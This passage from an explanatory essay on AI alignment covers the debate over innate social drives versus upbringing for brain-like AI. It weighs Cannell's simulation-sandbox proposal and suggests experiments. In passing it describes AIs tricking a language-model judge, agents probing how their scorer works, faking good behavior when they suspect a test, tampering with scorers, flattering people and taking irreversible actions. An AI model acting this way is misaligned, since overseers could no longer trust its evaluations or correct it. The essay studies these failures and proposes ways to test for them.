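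Developers could also have a language model calculate the reward, so they could write "don't harm anyone" instead of defining harm in code. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that reward failures will again become a serious problem because future reward functions will be written in code rather than ordinary language. Using a language model as the judge would weaken that argument, but it would also bring back the problem of AIs tricking the judge, which he associates with this approach.

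If researchers worked out the human social drives, they might not want to copy them all. Byrnes would leave out the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering, and perhaps make compassion stronger than it is in any human. He thinks the circuits behind these drives are separate enough to allow such changes, but expects side effects. He also worries that competition would favour companies whose AIs were more selfish.

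### Raising an AI in a simulated world

Cannell is more hopeful because he thinks similar learning systems trained on similar data develop similar minds. His proposal in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022) also relies on built-in mechanisms. Developers would start with something like the brain's capacity for empathy and love, try to improve on it, and test each version in a simulated world before releasing any.

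The tests would start with simple situations that call for empathy or altruism and become more demanding. Cannell thinks the simulated worlds needn't copy real physics closely, since helping and betraying others look much the same under very different physical laws. Because the AIs wouldn't suspect they were in a simulation, they would have no reason to fake good behavior. Developers could compare designs the way researchers compared image-recognition programs on ImageNet.

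A critic on LessWrong supported such tests but worried that the same starting program could develop well in a simulation and become dangerous in the real world. Cannell agreed that simulations alone weren't enough. He again compared them to ImageNet, which let researchers measure progress in image recognition but didn't provide the programs that recognised images. He proposed using enough varied simulated worlds to cover the situations the AI was likely to meet.

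Cannell's method depends heavily on the AI's ignorance, which rules out language models trained on internet text. The agents at OpenAI, for example, tried hard to figure out how their scorer worked. A developer could follow his plan only by giving up most of the human text that makes these models capable.

Byrnes replies that a loving upbringing works on children because they have innate drives that respond to it. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in human homes with great affection, and some of the animals later attacked them. Yudkowsky similarly argued years earlier that parents' kindness alone doesn't make a child kind, and that a programmer who wanted an AI to respond to kindness would have to design that response.

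Wolves and chimpanzees also differ from children in what they can learn, so comparing them with children doesn't isolate the effect of social drives. People with psychopathy are a better comparison because they can learn language and manners as others do, and Byrnes points out that plenty of them grew up in loving families. Nearly all the people in the twin studies that Miller cites had ordinary human drives, so the studies don't show how much upbringing would matter to a mind without those drives.

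Byrnes also doubts that an AI's childhood would have lasting effects. A brain-like AI would keep learning after its developers released it, so it might lose what they taught it, much as adults who move to a distant city may drop habits their parents taught them. But he thinks upbringing still matters, since people from different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect can do lasting damage. An AI might also take irreversible actions, or alter itself, before later experience changed what it had learned in childhood. He thinks suitable innate drives and suitable experience together produce good values.

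Raising an AI among real people could also be too slow. Byrnes imagines a brain-like AI that runs 1,000 times faster than a person and so gets 20 years of experience in about a week. If it needed 2,000 hours of live conversation, the conversation alone would take 83 days nonstop. Several copies could talk to different people at once, or the AI could learn by watching videos at high speed. Simulated companions would avoid the delay, but they would have to behave enough like people.

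### Observations that would favour each view

Researchers could test the role of upbringing with small agents that share one learning algorithm. Some would have a reward that depends partly on how others seem to feel, and some wouldn't. Half of each group would grow up in a simulated world where agents do better by helping, and the other half in one where they do better by cheating. The researchers would then move all the agents to a new world where they could sometimes steal food unnoticed, and let them keep learning.

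| Reward | Upbringing | Prediction if upbringing decides | Prediction if innate reward decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No social term | Kind | Rarely steals | Steals once it learns that nobody notices |
| No social term | Harsh | Steals | Steals |
| Social term | Kind | Rarely steals | Rarely steals |
| Social term | Harsh | Steals | Steals at first, then less |

The agents with a kind upbringing and no social reward matter most. If they stayed honest through a long period of further learning, Byrnes would have to give upbringing a larger role. If they soon began to steal, Cannell's proposal would depend on the empathy he builds in, and he and Byrnes would disagree mainly about how to build it.

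Researchers could train copies of one language model, varying only how much each copy trains on each kind of reward. Byrnes's account predicts that models will tamper with scorers more as training on automatic checks increases, and flatter people more as training on human approval increases. His claim that kindness needs either imitation or built-in social drives would be in doubt if a model still treated people well when it saw no sign of a test, even after its own experience far outweighed human text in its training. Silver and Sutton's proposal would be more plausible if stronger agents needed fewer corrections to their rewards, and less plausible if agents responded to each correction by finding a cleverer way to cheat.
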